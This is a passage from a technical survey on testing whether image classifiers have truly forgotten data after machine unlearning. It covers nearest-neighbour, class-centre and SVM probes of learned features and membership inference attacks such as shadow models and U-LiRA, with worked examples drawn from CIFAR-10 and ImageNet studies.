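This is useful for testing unlearning because a k-NN failure can show that every other decoder would fail too. If a test set has equal numbers of forgotten and retained images, with only those two labels, and the one-neighbour rule is wrong half the time, then the inequality implies that R* is also one half, so no decoder could do better than guessing. But the bound applies to the average error over all the test images. If k-NN does badly on airplanes and well on everything else in a ten-class test, the bound doesn't show that other decoders would also do badly on airplanes.

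The argument holds only if the nearest neighbour is close, and with hundreds of features it usually isn't. If points fill a square evenly, a smaller square holding 1% of them has sides a tenth as long. In a 512-dimensional cube, a smaller cube holding 1% of the points has sides 99.1% as long, so even the nearest 1% of the data can span almost the whole range of each feature. Distances also become nearly equal. For independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points is about 52% of the average with two features, but only about 3% with 512. A class difference confined to a few features then barely affects which neighbours are nearest.

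Trained networks are less extreme than this. Under neural collapse, the features of a ten-class network vary mainly in nine directions, and k-NN can work well within those. But a trace that survives unlearning may be faint and lie in other directions. A k-NN score near chance on a few thousand images is therefore much weaker evidence that the data has been forgotten than one might expect from the 1967 theorem.

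### Comparing with class centres

The nearest-class-centre rule stores only the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and assigns a new vector z to the class whose mean is closest. Since

‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2μ_c·z + ‖μ_c‖²

and the first term is the same for every class, this amounts to choosing the class with the highest value of μ_c·z − ½‖μ_c‖². The rule is therefore a linear classifier with weights fixed by the class means. Whenever it recovers airplanes, at least one linear layer can do so too.

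The nearest-class-centre rule differs from k-NN when a class has more than one cluster. Suppose airplanes in the sky have features near (−3, 0) and airplanes on a runway have features near (3, 0), in equal numbers. Their mean is (0, 0), where there are no airplanes. Ships form a single cluster near (3, 2). A runway airplane is about 3 units from the airplane centre but only about 2 from the ship centre, so the nearest-class-centre rule labels it "ship". Its nearest neighbours are other runway airplanes, so k-NN labels it correctly. A linear probe can also succeed here, because its boundary can be any line, including the horizontal one halfway between the runway airplanes and the ships.

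Gao and colleagues tracked this rule alongside their linear probe while using random labels to unlearn airplanes, and its accuracy stayed high, much as the probe's did. They conclude that the forgotten images still cluster around their class mean. But high accuracy shows only that the airplane images are closer to their own class mean than to any other, which can be true even if they are loosely spread around it.

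Class centres are particularly useful when few labelled images are available, because a handful can give a usable mean. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* uses this kind of attack in its few-example decoder, called prototype recovery.

### The neighbours of forgotten images

Another test is to look at which images lie closest to a forgotten one. Cai and colleagues did this with ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes. They trained a network without pianos, then gave it a piano and looked up the five nearest items in the full training collection. All five were pianos, but none of the five nearest were after ERASE edited the features. This is a single illustrative query, but it shows that features learned from other objects can group a class the network has never seen.

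Face recognition relies on the same effect, as systems routinely compare feature vectors to identify people who were not in the training data. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) points out that a model retrained without someone's photographs could still verify that two pictures show that person.

In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, Zakharov (2025) aims to make each image of a forgotten person less similar to all of that person's other images than to any image of somebody else. The main measure, Rank-1, is the share of queries for which the most similar image in a gallery shows the same person, which is the accuracy of k-NN with k = 1. For the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, the gallery contains other test images of the forgotten people and images from a separate set of 500 people. A harder version adds 75,000 distractor images.

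Zakharov adapted random labels, gradient ascent and several other unlearning methods to a face recognition network. These methods could reduce classification accuracy on the forgotten people but left the clusters of their faces largely intact, so nearest-neighbour search could still find them. Zakharov's alternative directly penalises similarity between features of the same person. One version penalises only the closest match for each image in a training batch, since one close match is enough for a Rank-1 success. Both versions aim for much more forgetting than a retrained model would achieve.

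k-NN needs labels for its stored images, but an attacker might not have any. Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, look for clusters without using labels. With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, they sort features into nine groups and then into ten, and compare how well separated the groups are. If ten groups fit better, the forgotten class probably still forms a cluster of its own. They use three measures of separation and judge fine-tuning and gradient ascent to be unsafe, but retraining and their own method, DECAF, to be safe.

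The differences behind those verdicts are very small. For fine-tuning, two of the three measures were better with nine groups than with ten. The third, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.001 higher with ten. For DECAF, it was 0.002 lower with ten. Without repeated runs to show how much these scores vary by chance, the comparison can't support a firm ranking of the methods. Counting how many forgotten images end up in the same group would be more informative.

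### k-NN on new datasets

In the largest k-NN study of unlearning, Kim and colleagues removed 100, 200 or 300 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50 and then used its features to classify three other datasets. Office-Home has about 15,500 pictures of objects in 65 classes, in styles from photographs to clip art. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and DomainNet-126 has photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art in 126 classes. For each dataset, they stored the features of 80% of the images and classified each remaining image by a vote of its five nearest stored neighbours, using cosine distance.

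The forgotten images are not used in the vote. A high score shows that the features can distinguish new images, such as photos of two warbler species, but not that the network would recognise anything in the forget set. The difference between this score and the retrained model's score is what can count as evidence about forgetting.

When Kim and colleagues chose the 100 classes to forget at random, that difference was small even for the original model, which had forgotten nothing. It scored 80.3% on Office-Home, 43.4% on CUB and 84.0% on DomainNet-126, while the retrained model scored 77.3%, 36.9% and 82.0%. A network presumably learns most of the same features from the 900 remaining classes. If the forget set contains a few breeds of dog, for instance, the retain set still has many others.

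This makes it hard to tell a good unlearning method from one that does nothing. Kim and colleagues combine the k-NN results with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the geometry of two networks' features is:

AGR = (1 − average k-NN gap from the retrained model) × CKA with the retrained model

A perfect score is 1. Pseudo-labelling, which retrains the model to assign each forgotten image to the retained class that the original model considered most likely, scored 0.84. Applying the same formula to the original model gives 0.81.

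They therefore also chose to forget the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the new datasets. To measure similarity, they averaged the original network's features for each class and computed the cosine similarity between the averages. For Office-Home, they chose the closest match for each of the 65 classes, then the next 35 most similar. A model retrained without these classes lacks much of what the original learned, and an unlearned model should lose about as much.

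The table gives k-NN accuracy for these choices. DUCK moves the features of each forgotten image towards the nearest wrong class centre, and contrastive unlearning is designed to separate forgotten images from retained ones in feature space.

| Model | Office-Home: 100 random | 100 similar | 300 similar | CUB: 100 random | 100 similar | 300 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
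| Retrained | 77.3% | 66.1% | 55.1% | 36.9% | 23.9% | 14.0% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 80.3% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| DUCK | 79.8% | 73.6% | 71.3% | 39.0% | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 75.8% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 33.9% | 13.7% | 29.9% |
| SCRUB | 74.7% | 8.9% | 13.8% | 42.2% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| SalUn | 38.5% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

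Removing similar classes made a clear difference. With 300 bird-like classes removed, retraining cut the CUB score from 43.4% to 14.0%, but pseudo-labelling cut it only to 35.8%. Judged by its outputs, the pseudo-labelled model had forgotten the classes almost perfectly, with 1.0% accuracy on the forget set, but its features evidently kept much information about birds that a network trained without those classes would lack. The effect was weaker on DomainNet-126, where the retrained model still scored 77.1% with 300 similar classes removed and the pseudo-labelled model scored 83.2%.

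The lowest scores in the table mostly reflect damage to the network. After gradient ascent on 100 random classes, the network classified 11.4% of the retain set correctly, compared with 76.0% for the retrained model. SCRUB's retain accuracy fell to 0.1% when it was used to forget the 100 classes most like Office-Home. Features that no longer distinguish anything give a low k-NN score on any dataset. SalUn left the features nearly intact in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments but collapsed here, where Kim and colleagues ran it on the forget set alone, with no retain data to limit the harm.

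Contrastive unlearning shows why one should check retain accuracy even when the k-NN score is less extreme. On Office-Home, its k-NN score was 53.3% with 100 similar classes removed and 70.6% with 300, although removing more classes should lower the score. Its retain accuracy was only 59.8% with 100 classes removed, compared with 81.5% with 300, so the lower k-NN score probably reflects general damage to the model.

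Kim and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and Swin-T, a vision transformer, but only with 100 random classes removed. Pseudo-labelling's k-NN accuracy differed from the retrained model's by an average of 3.4 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 for Swin-T. For gradient ascent, the average gaps were 31.1 and 32.1 points. This broadly matches the pattern for ResNet-50. However, both networks, including the retrained versions, started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes most of the same classes. The retrained models had therefore probably already learned from images of the classes they were supposed never to have seen.

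k-NN is fast. In the run with the 100 classes most like CUB, it took 17 seconds, whereas measuring ordinary accuracy on ImageNet took about 1,000 seconds. It needs no training, but the vote relies on the new dataset's labels, so Kim and colleagues are only partly right to describe their evaluation as needing no training or label supervision.

### The widest margin

To distinguish forgotten data (y = +1) from retained data (y = −1), an SVM gives each feature vector z the score w·z + b and predicts the label y from the score's sign. If one straight boundary can separate the two groups, usually infinitely many can. The SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip around it, because new images near the old ones should then still fall on the correct side.

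The distance from z to the boundary is |w·z + b| / ‖w‖. If we scale w and b so that the closest training images score exactly +1 and −1, the strip, called the margin, has width 2/‖w‖. The margin is therefore widest when w is shortest.

Real classes overlap, so the SVM has to tolerate some errors. It charges each image a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − y(w·z + b)). A forgotten image with a score of 1.5 costs nothing. At 0.4 it is on the correct side but inside the margin, and costs 0.6. At −1 it is on the wrong side and costs 2. Fitting the SVM means minimising

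½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))

where C sets the price of errors. A large C produces a narrow margin that fits the training images closely, and a small C accepts more violations in return for a wider one. Apart from using hinge loss instead of cross-entropy, this is the linear probe's objective with two labels. Dividing by CN, for N training images, shows that the probe's penalty λ corresponds to 1/(CN). With 50,000 images, C = 1 is equivalent to λ = 0.00002.

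Images beyond the margin have zero loss, and removing them would not move the boundary. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the images on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. To handle more than two classes, one can fit an SVM for each class against all the others and combine their predictions, as in *Efficient Machine Unlearning by Model Splitting and Core Sample Selection* (2025).

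### Curved boundaries

The fitted w is always a weighted sum of support vectors, so the score of a new vector z depends only on its dot products with them. A kernel SVM replaces those dot products with another measure of similarity, K:

score(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(zᵢ, z) + b

Each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and C and is zero for images that are not support vectors. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel,

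K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose the forgotten class fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin and the retained classes fill a ring between radius 2 and radius 3. An unlearning method might produce something like this by shrinking the forgotten features towards the centre of all the others. No line can separate the disc from the ring. A separating line would need a score w·x + b that is positive on the disc and negative on the ring. For every point r in the ring, −r is also in the ring, so both their scores would be negative, and so would the sum of those scores, 2b. But b is the score at the origin, which is in the disc, so b must be positive.

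A Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 solves the problem with five stored points. We give the origin a weight of 4, give the ring points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) a weight of 1 each, and set b to −0.5. We chose these weights by hand, so a fitted SVM would have somewhat different ones.

| Point | Where it lies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Centre of the disc | 2.96 |
| (1, 0) | Edge of the disc | 1.14 |
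| (2, 0) | Inner edge of the ring | −1.00 |
| (1.41, 1.41) | Inner edge, between two stored points | −0.58 |
| (3, 0) | Outer edge of the ring | −1.07 |

The boundary, where the score is zero, is a closed curve between the disc and the ring. Adding x² + y² as a third feature also separates them. This feature is at most 1 in the disc and at least 4 in the ring, so a flat plane at 2.5 divides the two. Kernels can separate the two regions without the tester having to know which feature to add.

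The SVM's behaviour depends on the kernel width σ. With a very small σ, only the closest support vectors affect the score, so the SVM behaves much like k-NN and can memorise its training images. With a very large σ, the boundary becomes almost straight. A poor choice of σ is especially harmful in high dimensions. For example, two random vectors with 512 independent, standardised features are about 32 units apart. With σ = 1, the kernel value between them is e^−512, which is effectively zero, so nearly every new image gets the score b and hence the same label. With σ = 32, the kernel value is about 0.61, which is large enough for the support vectors to affect the score. An SVM can therefore fail because of its settings alone, so testers should choose C and σ on validation images before they treat a failure as evidence of forgetting.

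### Two jobs for SVMs

Unlearning researchers use SVM-style classifiers to read class information from features. Cai and colleagues trained detectors with a Gaussian kernel to separate forgotten from retained classes, and averaged the results over 21 combinations of model and number of forgotten classes. The forgotten classes were still easy to detect after unlearning with Lee and colleagues' ESC (AUC 0.930) or with POUR-P, a projection method from *POUR* (AUC 0.932).

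Researchers more often use SVMs to infer membership from a network's output confidence, as in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) and a separate test by Kim and colleagues. These SVMs never receive the network's features. Kim and colleagues' score of 99% for pseudo-labelling means that the SVM classified 99% of the forget set as images outside the training data, even though the same network's features had hardly changed.

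## Membership inference attacks with one rule for all examples

Kim and colleagues' 99% score for pseudo-labelling came from a membership inference attack. The simplest such attacks apply the same decision rule to every example. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls these population attacks.

### The membership game

Hayes and colleagues define success through a game between a challenger and an attacker.

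1. The challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set from the training data and applies an unlearning method.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads they pick an example from the forget set, and on tails one that the model has never seen, from the same source as the training data.
3. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned model, and guesses how the coin fell. They may know the training algorithm, the unlearning method and the kind of data involved.

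The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of forgotten examples and the share of never-seen examples that they identify correctly. An attacker who always answers "forgotten" gets all of the first group right and none of the second, and so scores 50%. If unlearning produced the same distribution of models as retraining, no attacker could do better than 50%, because a retrained model has never seen the forget set either. But an accuracy of 50% may also mean that the attacker used a poor rule.

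### Why training leaves a trace

Training lowers a network's loss on the training examples. The cross-entropy loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so the loss is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.51 at p = 0.6. Much of what the network learns, such as what wings look like, also lowers the loss on airplanes it hasn't seen. But a large network can also fit details of individual training images, which lowers the loss only on those images. Members of the training set therefore tend to have lower loss and higher confidence than non-members.

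The difference varies a lot. For *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) retrained a ResNet-18 on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. It classified all of those images correctly, and 94.4% of the test images. An attacker who called every correctly classified image a member would be right about all the members but only 5.6% of the non-members, for an accuracy of 52.8%. Hayes and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random crops and flips that make pictures harder to memorise). Their networks averaged only 73% accuracy on test images, and a population attack on the original models was right more than 78% of the time.

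An attack's score on an unlearned model is hard to interpret without its score on the original model. If the attack scored only 53% on the original, a score of 51% after unlearning provides little evidence about whether the method worked.

### From a threshold to shadow models

The simplest attack classifies an example as a member if the model's confidence in the correct class is above a chosen threshold. Suppose 80% of members and 50% of non-members have a confidence above 0.95. With equal numbers of each, a threshold of 0.95 gives an accuracy of (80% + 50%)/2 = 65%. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this attack is almost as accurate as a much more complex neural-network attack.

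An attacker with some labelled members and non-members can train a classifier instead of choosing the threshold by hand. Logistic regression on the loss alone still uses a single threshold, but it learns from the data which side means "member". This helps after unlearning, because a method that goes too far can give forgotten images a higher loss than never-seen ones. A support vector machine with a nonlinear boundary can also separate a middle range of losses from both extremes, for example by classifying very low and very high losses as members.

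The attack's input also affects what it can detect. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all the classes, measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which class is correct. Suppose a network gives an airplane picture a probability of 0.991 for "airplane" and 0.001 for each of the other nine classes. The loss is 0.009 and the entropy is 0.07. If an unlearning method swaps the probabilities of "airplane" and "frog", the loss rises to 6.9 but the entropy stays at 0.07, so an attack that uses only entropy would miss the change. The full vector of probabilities, together with the true label, contains the information in both the loss and the entropy, but a classifier needs more examples to learn a good rule from it.

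All of these attacks require examples whose membership the attacker already knows, and an outsider may have none. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* with shadow models, which the attacker trains to learn how members and non-members score.

1. Collect data resembling the target model's training data. Shokri and colleagues also generated such data artificially, either from statistics about the population or by searching for inputs that the target model classifies with high confidence.
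2. Train several shadow models in the same way as the target, each on a known part of this data. If the target comes from a commercial training service, the attacker can use the same service.
3. Run every shadow model on its own training examples and on examples it has not seen. Save each output vector with the label "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell "in" from "out", with a separate one for each class, because the outputs for different classes follow different patterns.
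5. Query the target model with the example in question, and give its output to the attack model for that example's class.

Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on classifiers that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 retail purchase records. Its median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. With entirely synthetic shadow data, it was still 90% for Google. On hospital discharge records from Texas it was above 70%, which is worrying because membership can reveal a person's diagnosis, for example if the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease.

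Hayes and colleagues report that Graves and colleagues applied this attack directly to unlearned models, using half of the training data for the target and half for shadow models. But the shadow models, unlike the target, have not unlearned anything, so the attack model learns what ordinary members look like. A forgotten picture with an abnormally high loss does not look like an ordinary member, so the attack will probably classify it as a non-member, even though the abnormal loss reveals that it was once a member.

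### Three protocols for unlearned models

Many unlearning researchers skip the shadow models and train the attack on the unlearned model's outputs. They can do this because they know which examples were in the forget set, which a real attacker usually would not. Three versions are common, and papers often call all of them just "MIA".

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) train the attack to separate the forget set from test images. They record the unlearned model's loss on equal numbers of each, fit a logistic regression to the losses, and measure its average accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. The ideal accuracy is 50%, which is chance level.

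In one experiment they removed 100 images of a single CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. The attack was right 65.3% of the time on the original model, 54.0% on the retrained one, and 78.0% on the one unlearned with SCRUB, their own method. SCRUB had pushed the error on those images so high that they stood out more than before. The researchers therefore added a "rewind" step, which measures the final model's error on held-out images of the same class, then goes back to the saved checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. This lowered the attack's accuracy to 58.7%.

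In *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto train their attack, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, to separate the retain set from test images using the entropy of the unlearned model's outputs. They apply it to the forget set and report the share classified as members. The target is the retrained model's share. A higher share suggests that the network still encodes information about the images. A lower one suggests what they call the Streisand effect, where the attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Fine-tuning left the share too high, and Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, could push it too low. Their forget set had 25 images, so a single image changes the share by four percentage points.

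Jia and colleagues also train on retained and test images, but use the model's confidence and count the opposite answer:

MIA-efficacy = number of forget-set examples called non-members / size of the forget set

Removing a whole CIFAR-10 class gave the retrained model an MIA-efficacy of 100%, while removing a random 10% of the training images gave only 13.1%. Neither retrained model had seen the forgotten images. The model retrained without the class had never learned it, so it presumably gave the correct label almost no probability. The model retrained without the random images classified most of them confidently, as it did most test images, and the attack labeled confidently classified images as members.

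The 13.1% figure also shows how weak the attack is. For a retrained model, a random forget set is unseen data like the test set, so the attack should also label about 13% of test images as non-members. Even if it labelled every retained image correctly, its accuracy at separating retained from test images would be only about 57%.

### One model, three verdicts

The following invented example applies all three protocols to the same networks. Each group has 100 images, and for simplicity a network's confidence in an image's correct class is either high or low. The original, retrained and unlearned networks give the same results on retained and test images, and differ only on the forget set.

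| Images | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retained images, any model | 95 | 5 |
| Test images, any model | 80 | 20 |
| Forget set, original model | 95 | 5 |
| Forget set, retrained model | 80 | 20 |
| Forget set, unlearned model | 30 | 70 |

The unlearning has overcorrected, because the model makes low-confidence predictions on 70 of the forgotten images, while a model never trained on them would do so on only 20.

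With Kurmanji and colleagues' protocol, the best rule for this model is to label low-confidence images as forgotten. It correctly classifies 70 forgotten images and 80 test images, or 75% of the total. For the original model, the best rule is to label high-confidence images as forgotten, which correctly classifies 95 forgotten images and 20 test images, or 57.5%. In the other two protocols, an attack trained on retained and test images learns to label high-confidence images as members and the rest as non-members.

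| Score | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, forget set against test images | 57.5% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of forget set called members | 95% | 80% | 30% | The retrained model's, 80% |
| MIA-efficacy | 5% | 20% | 70% | The retrained model's, 20%, or "higher is better" |

The unlearned model ranks worst of the three by accuracy, since its forgotten images are even easier to pick out than the original model's. It ranks best by MIA-efficacy if higher is better, beating retraining by 50 points. The second and third scores always add up to 100%, so they contain the same information, and the rankings differ only because of how one interprets the scores.

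Jia and colleagues write that a higher MIA-efficacy implies less information about the forget set, but also that a good method should come close to the retrained model and that higher is not necessarily better. Their results tables follow the second reading by giving each method's gap from retraining. Later papers have often kept only the first. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* treats a higher score as stronger privacy protection, and *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) presents a score of 0.99 on CIFAR-100 as evidence that the method effectively removes the information.

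When the forget set is a whole class, "higher is better" does less harm, because the retrained model scores close to 100%. Even then, a high score doesn't mean that the network has forgotten the class. After Jia and colleagues fine-tuned their network to forget a CIFAR-10 class, it still classified 77.5% of the forgotten images correctly, yet its MIA-efficacy was 75%. At least half of the images must therefore have been both correctly classified and labelled non-members, presumably because the network had become less confident about them. For a random forget set, "higher is better" rewards the overshooting in the example above.

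For other scores, too, it is unclear whether higher or lower is better. Jia and colleagues define a second score, MIA-Privacy, which applies the attack to the retain set and for which lower is better. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) marks the attack's AUC as "lower is better" but gives 0.50 as the ideal. Under "lower is better", an AUC of 0.30 would beat 0.50, even though an attacker could reverse every guess and get 0.70. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by converting accuracy to |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is 0.5 for an accuracy of either 75% or 25%. It compares 18 unlearning methods, first with a population attack that takes little compute, then with a stronger attack on the methods that passed.

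When the attack can barely separate retained from test images, MIA-efficacy can also depend heavily on the ratio of the two. In an experiment in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025), small changes to this ratio, which stayed near 1, could move a score based on correct classification to 0 or 1. Similar changes could move four other versions of the score, including ones based on confidence and entropy, to any value in between.

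Jia and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest how MIA-efficacy can jump to 1. If a model correctly classifies all retained images and 94.4% of test images, an attack that uses only correctness will call correctly classified images members as long as the two groups are equal in size. With 6% more test images than retained ones, most correctly classified images come from the test set, as do all the misclassified ones, so the best rule is to call every image a non-member. MIA-efficacy is then 1 for any model with these accuracies, including one that has forgotten nothing. Testers should therefore fix the ratio of test to retained images in advance and report how well the attack separates the two groups.

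### When the comparison images differ

The membership game requires the never-seen example to come from the same source as the forgotten one. Otherwise the attacker can win without detecting any memory of training. Suppose the forget set is all of CIFAR-10's airplane training images and the comparison set is the whole ten-class test set. A model retrained without airplanes gets every airplane wrong and perhaps 94% of the other images right, so it classifies about 85% of the test set correctly. An attacker who calls every misclassified image forgotten is then right about all the forgotten images and 85% of the test images, for an average accuracy of about 92%. This attacker is only using the model's mistakes to recognise airplanes. If the comparison set contains only airplanes, the same rule's accuracy falls to 50%.

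Kurmanji and colleagues warn about this and take their test images from the same class as the forget set. Matching difficulty is harder than matching classes. For example, if the owner is removing mislabelled pictures, a retrained model will have a very high loss on most of them and a low loss on most correctly labelled test images. Partohaghighi and colleagues build some forget sets from the 10% of training images on which the original model has the highest loss. Ordinary test images of the same classes would be easier on average, so an attack could tell them apart from the forget set even on a retrained model.

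Running the attack on a retrained model can expose such a mismatch, but with few images the result is noisy. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed one CIFAR-100 class of 400 images, the attack's accuracy on the retrained model averaged 55.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. On the original model, it averaged 61.7%, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a model that had seen the class from one that had not.

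Hayes and colleagues avoid the mismatch by selecting images at random. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, so each image was in the training set of about half the networks. For each network, they unlearned random sets of 200 images from one class and compared each set with 200 images of the same class that the network had not seen. Because the selection was random, neither group was harder on average. A tester who receives a finished model and a list of images to delete can't randomize the groups this way, because the owner has already chosen the forget set.

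In this fairer comparison, Kurmanji and colleagues' attack was the strongest population attack that Hayes and colleagues tried. Its accuracy fell from over 78% on the original models to under 55% after SCRUB or Jia and colleagues' sparsity method. Random assignment balances difficulty between groups, but the attack still uses one rule for easy and hard pictures. A typical picture may have a low loss even if the network wasn't trained on it, while an odd one may have a high loss even if it was in the training set. A single threshold will tend to misclassify both, so Hayes and colleagues argue that population attacks make unlearning look more private than it is.

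## Membership inference attacks fitted to each example

Suppose an attacker scores each image by a network's confidence in the correct class. Image A scores about 5 if the network was trained on it and then unlearned it, and about 1 if the network was never trained on it. For image B, these scores are reversed. One unlearned model can produce both patterns. A could be an odd picture that only a network trained on it would label confidently, and the unlearning stopped too early to remove that confidence. B could be an easy picture that almost any network labels correctly, but the unlearning went too far and left the network less confident than if it had never been trained on B.

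If A and B appear equally often, half of the forgotten images score 5 and half score 1, and the same is true of the never-seen images. A population attack, which uses one rule for all images, therefore can't be right more than 50% of the time. An attacker with a separate rule for each image can take a score above 3 to mean "forgotten" for A and "never seen" for B. If scores vary around these values with a standard deviation of 1, this attacker is right 97.7% of the time.

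### The likelihood-ratio attack

To find the rule for A, an attacker has to know how A scores when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, does this by training shadow models, some with A and some without. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), setting the threshold separately for each example makes membership attacks much stronger. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks.

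Let Q₁ be the distribution of networks trained on random datasets that include an example z, and Q₀ the distribution when the datasets leave z out. Given a network θ, the ideal attack computes

P(θ | Q₁) / P(θ | Q₀)

and calls z a member if this ratio is above some threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test finds more members for the same rate of false alarms.

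That guarantee applies to the exact ratio, which nobody can compute for a network with millions of weights. LiRA therefore replaces the network with a single number, the probability p that it gives to z's correct class, and uses shadow models to estimate how p varies in each world. It also rescales p with the logit function:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

For most images, p is bunched just below 1. Rescaling spreads these values out, turning 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 into 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. The rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution, so the attacker only has to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each world.

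### Adding the unlearning step

Like Shokri and colleagues' attack, ordinary LiRA would test an unlearned model for the wrong thing, because its shadow models have not unlearned anything. Hayes and colleagues therefore add the unlearning method to the first world and call the result U-LiRA. It attacks one image as follows.

1. Draw a random dataset that includes the image, and train a network on it.
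2. Unlearn the image, and record the scaled logit that the unlearned network gives its correct class.
3. Train another network on the same dataset without the image, and record its scaled logit.
4. Repeat with new datasets, then fit one normal distribution to the forgotten scores and another to the never-seen scores.
5. Compute the image's scaled logit o on the network under attack, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

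If the fitted distributions are N(μ₁, σ₁²) for forgotten and N(μ₀, σ₀²) for never seen, the membership probability is

N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²)]

and the attacker guesses "forgotten" if it is above one half.

For example, suppose an image's forgotten scores follow N(2, 1), its never-seen scores follow N(1, 1), and the network under attack gives it a score of 2.5. Leaving out a constant that cancels, the curves' heights at 2.5 are e^−0.125 = 0.88 and e^−1.125 = 0.32, so the membership probability is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.32), or about 0.73. The two curves overlap so much that the best rule for this image, guessing "forgotten" above 1.5, is right only 69% of the time, however many shadow models are trained.

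### Ten thousand unlearned networks

Hayes and colleagues tested U-LiRA on the same 256 CIFAR-10 networks as the population attacks. From each network, they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets. For each of the class's 5,000 training images, they found 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

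Without any unlearning, U-LiRA did about as well as the best population attack. After SCRUB or the sparsity method, the population attack beat guessing by less than five percentage points. U-LiRA's margin was two to three times as large, so its accuracy was at most about 65%. That is far from certain identification, but the population attack had missed at least half of the leak, even though it could train on outputs from the model it was attacking.

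The effect of unlearning varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. Hayes and colleagues compared each image's membership probability before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 networks that had the image in the forget set. Most methods lowered the probability for a large share of the images, but every method raised it for some. A model owner who unlearns 200 people's photographs may leave a few of those people easier to identify as part of the training data than before.

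Unlearning can also reduce privacy for people who never asked for deletion. After NegGrad+, the attack did better than before on nearly 70% of the retained images, and after SCRUB and the sparsity method it did better on more than half. Hayes and colleagues suggest this happens because many unlearning methods train further on the retain set, which gives the network more chance to memorise it.

Chance also affects the result for a single network. For one image, the researchers made 100 networks that had unlearned it with SCRUB and differed only in the order of the training batches. The average membership probability was above 0.9, but U-LiRA misclassified ten of the networks. A tester with only one unlearned network could happen to have one of those ten.

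U-LiRA can also fail because scores don't follow a normal distribution. Suppose an image gets very low scores in half of the unlearned networks and very high scores in the rest, while its scores in networks that never saw it form a single hump with the same mean and spread. U-LiRA then fits the same normal curve to both sets of scores, even though they are distributed differently. In an invented example of this kind, U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%. It rose to nearly 80% with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at every observed score and adds the bumps together. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

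### Attacking the images that are hardest to forget

Hayes and colleagues picked their forget sets at random. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that choosing images at random understates the risk, because networks memorise most images only slightly. They ran ordinary LiRA to find "vulnerable" images, which it identifies easily, and "protected" ones, which it doesn't. They then unlearned 600 of each together and attacked the vulnerable ones.

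Their attack, RULI, uses kernel density estimates instead of normal curves. It also takes its never-seen scores from networks that unlearned other images but never trained on image A. Unlearning other images can shift a network's score on A, so a network retrained without A, as in step 3 above, is the wrong comparison. Hayes and colleagues had done much the same in practice, since all of their shadow models had unlearned something.

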